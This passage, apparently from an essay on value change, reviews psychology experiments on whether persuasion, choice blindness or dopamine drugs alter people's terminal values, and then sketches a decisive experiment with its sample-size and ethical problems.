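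Another experiment at the same university supports this suspicion. The experimenter kept Rokeach's procedure but replaced civil rights with labour unions and freedom with happiness, using real figures that showed a similar pattern. Equality rose no more in these students' rankings than in those of untreated students. When he replaced only freedom and kept civil rights, equality rose by about 2.3 places over six weeks. If exposing an inconsistency were enough, both versions should have worked. Students in 1970 may have found it much more painful to look selfish about civil rights than about unions. Even in the version that worked, their attitudes towards civil rights did not measurably improve.

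The rise of freedom in Rokeach's own results is also odd, because his message implied that students already cared too much about their own freedom. They may have been copying one another. The table put freedom first because it had the best average rank, but a typical student ranked it only about fifth and so would have thought that other students cared about it more. But copying the average student can't explain why equality rose, since the same table ranked it eleventh.

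All these explanations leave something in the students unchanged, whether it is their picture of themselves as fair, their dislike of seeming selfish or their wish to resemble their peers. In Rokeach's version, the students would probably endorse the change on reflection, because it followed from their own standards. McLellan concluded that an experimenter can probably change values only in directions that fit people's existing picture of themselves. That would protect people from a manipulator who wanted them to despise equality, but not from one who chose one of the many things they already admired and promoted it, as a recruiter does by offering a cause.

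### Taking the method outside the laboratory

In 1979, Rokeach and his colleagues turned the procedure into a half-hour television programme, which Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984) describe in *The great American values test*. The researchers designed it to make viewers rank freedom, equality and a world of beauty higher. Local stations showed it in one part of Washington State, and people in a nearby city who could not receive it served as a comparison. Viewers' rankings moved in the intended direction. Weeks later, anti-racist and environmental organisations wrote to residents asking for money, and people who had watched without interruption gave more than people who had not watched.

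The letters strengthen the study because few people who opened one would have connected it with a television programme. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who watched a full half hour about values may have been more generous to begin with. Comparing two cities only partly solves this problem.

*Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports that successful dieters valued wisdom more than happiness, while unsuccessful dieters did not. In this later trial, the experimenters then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to a version of Rokeach's method, a group discussion or no treatment. Those who received Rokeach's method lost more weight over two months, and the difference lasted another year. The changes in their rankings suggest that they lost weight because wisdom had become more important to them relative to happiness.

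This is an impressive treatment, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether terminal values changed. The participants wanted to lose weight and had just learned that people who value wisdom succeed at it, so they had a reason to value wisdom as a means to losing weight. Only a test that removed the link between wisdom and weight loss could show whether they had also come to value wisdom for its own sake.

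Ordinary persuasion can also change how people rank their values. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen used a persuasive message to raise the rank people gave to "a world of beauty", and the increase lasted at least a month. But few people have strong views about how important beauty is compared with 17 other values, so this may have been one of the easiest to change.

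Grube (1994), in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, reviewed the research on Rokeach's method and concluded that it can produce long-term changes in values, attitudes and behaviour, but that the psychological mechanism needs clarification. For hidden optimisers, the mechanism matters more than the size of the effect, because a student who has corrected an inconsistency and a student who is afraid of looking selfish can give the same ranking.

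### Why most changes fade

Lasting effects like Rokeach's are probably exceptional. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, expect most changes in values to be temporary. People rarely think about their values, so after an unusual experience the old ones keep guiding what they notice and do. A change should last if the same influence is repeated, as when an immigrant hears a new language every day, or if a single event makes someone think hard about a value and connect it with many parts of their life.

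In one experiment, American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of either "I" or "we", read a matching story, and then rated their values. Those who had been thinking "I" gave more importance to individualistic values, and those who had been thinking "we" to collective ones. In Dietrich and List's model, the task changed which considerations were on participants' minds and left their underlying ranking alone. This describes the result better than saying that the task changed what they wanted for its own sake, which would be a strange effect for a short task to have.

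In other experiments, people wrote down their reasons for holding a value. This alone changed how important they said it was, apparently because they had never thought about it before. People who already had good reasons for a value did not change. This suggests that working out why you care about something, before anyone has an interest in changing your mind, is a modest defence against manipulation. It only helps against influences you notice, however, because you cannot resist something that brings a value to mind without your awareness. Bardi and Goodwin think that people resist open attempts to persuade them, and that this is why most real changes in values do not come from direct persuasion.

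Observational studies are consistent with this picture but can't confirm it. Business students came to value their own success more and other people's welfare less during their degrees. Finnish schoolchildren and students valued security more and stimulation less after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than similar groups had before. These studies had no randomly assigned control groups, and the Finnish study compared different people before and after the attacks.

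All this research also relies on people's reports of their own values. Bardi and Goodwin define a value as having changed when someone rates or ranks it differently, because they assume that people know what their values are. But *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) points out that people may be unable to judge what they value, may say what the questioner will approve of, and may have "values" that do not affect their behaviour. If Byrnes is right about imagined approval, the second problem is worse, because people would be giving answers that impress themselves as well as the experimenter.

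### Defending answers they never gave

Experiments on choice blindness show how little people may know about their own opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, some of them general principles and others about current issues such as government surveillance of the internet. The survey was on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue. When participants turned the page, two of the statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, so their marks now seemed to support the reverse of what they had said.

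The experimenter then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Many gave fluent arguments for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

This does not show that their moral values had changed. People trust their own handwriting, so someone who finds a mark in the "agree" column will look for reasons they put it there. Some participants may have been too embarrassed to say they had made a mistake. The participants had acquired a false belief about their own views, and nobody in this study checked whether it had any lasting effect.

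In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether misleading people about their own political opinions has a lasting effect on those opinions. In the first experiment, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. A second experiment, with 232 people, found the same.

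This experiment is the closest of those described here to what a hidden optimiser would do. Someone else chose the direction of the change, and the participants did much of the persuading themselves without knowing that anything had happened. A manipulator who could get a person to defend a position might not need to supply any arguments.

Even so, a political opinion is seldom a terminal value. Someone who cares about both the climate and poor motorists can switch between supporting and opposing higher petrol taxes by thinking more about one of these concerns. The participants also had a reason to agree with the false answer, because they believed it was their own. Suppose an experimenter showed them the original survey and explained the trick. If their opinions immediately went back, the experiment had changed little more than a belief about themselves. If they said the original answer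 now seemed wrong, they had started to endorse the new one for reasons that no longer depended on the trick.

### Urges caused by a drug

Some influences create new wants without the person being given any reasons for them, true or false. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, and some of them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

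Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, examined 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. At least one of four impulse control disorders affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one. Problem gambling affected 5% of all patients. The study didn't assign drugs at random and assessed each patient only once, so it can't show by itself that the drugs caused the behaviour or how long it lasted. But the problems often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which makes it hard to doubt that the drugs cause them.

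A patient who had never gambled before taking the drug and now spends every night at a casino has not usually learned anything new about the odds, so the drug is more likely than any of the persuasion experiments to have changed a want directly. The want may also be terminal, because the patient isn't gambling for the sake of anything else. But the patient may always have felt some attraction to gambling, and the drug may have weakened their ability to resist it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a record of the patient's bets would fit both accounts.

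Many patients hide what they are doing, are ashamed of it and are relieved when it stops, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The drug changed these patients' desires but not which desires they wanted to have.

However, the study could not have found much else because it looked for disorders, which clinicians diagnose when behaviour is excessive and causes trouble. If the same drug gave another patient a passion for painting, and they happily painted every day, nobody would diagnose compulsive painting unless it began to damage the patient's life. Counting disorders therefore selects the new wants that people are likely to reject and leaves out those they may have come to endorse. To find out how often a drug changes endorsed values, researchers would have to ask patients about everything they had started or stopped caring about, and ask again after a change of dose.

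The drug's effect shows that a process can alter strong wants without first changing a person's beliefs. But the drug is not a hidden optimiser, since it has no aim and does not steer patients towards casinos in particular. Its effect also does not show whether anything in a healthy mind changes wants this way to pursue status.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies includes all the steps that would settle what an influence had changed. A study that did would covertly alter a value, correct every related belief, reveal the influence, and check months later whether people still endorsed the altered value.

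An experiment to test whether influence can make a value terminal would have to start before the influence, to show that the value was not terminal already. Participants would make real choices, some in public and some anonymously, that showed how much they cared about two things, such as natural beauty and local history. They would also make choices on the assumption that neither had any further benefits.

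The experimenters would then randomly steer some people towards beauty, some towards history and the rest towards neither. If each group afterwards approved of whichever value it had received, the approval would have come from the influence. The experimenters would need two opposite directions because, if everyone moved towards beauty and approved of it, they might simply have discovered something worth caring about.

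Next, everyone would receive the same accurate information about both causes, including how much good a donation would do, and the experimenters would check that they believed it. Some weeks later, they would explain exactly what they had done and offer to help anyone who wanted to undo it. After several more months, they would measure the choices again. How far the original shift survived would show what had changed:

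| What happens to the shift | What the influence probably changed |
|---|---|
| It disappears when choices are anonymous | What people say, or how much they want approval |
| It disappears when people have accurate beliefs | Beliefs, and the instrumental goals that depend on them |
| It survives, but people want to be rid of it once they know the cause | A terminal value that they do not endorse |
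| It survives, and people still want to keep it months after learning the cause | A terminal value that they endorse |

The last row would still leave some doubt. People may stand by a value because they dislike admitting that someone fooled them, and those who resent the influence most may refuse to come back for the final test. The experimenters would need to follow up with as many participants as they could and compare them with people who had received the same message openly.

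The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs roughly

16 × (spread of individual changes ÷ difference between the groups)²

people. In Rokeach's kind of survey, the changes in one value's rank have a spread, or standard deviation, of about four places. An influence that moved the average by two places would require 64 people in each group. If only a quarter of that shift survived the corrections and the explanation, the experimenters would need 1,024 people in each group to detect what was left, and all of them would have to stay for months.

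The greater obstacle is ethical. People can't give informed consent to a covert change in a particular value, because telling them about it would make it overt. Experimenters who deceive participants normally explain the deception afterwards and try to leave them as they were. Here an explanation might not restore the old value, which is the possibility the experiment is meant to test. Someone like Beth might decline to have the change undone, and her refusal would result from the change itself.

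Participants could agree in advance that the study might influence them in a way they would learn about only later, and they could rule out changes to particular values, such as their religion or their loyalty to their families. An ethics committee might accept this for a mild change in how much someone cares about local history. But people may give up a preference like that easily because little else in their lives depends on it, so the result would be weak evidence of whether a recruiter or an unconscious drive for status could change the values someone lives by.
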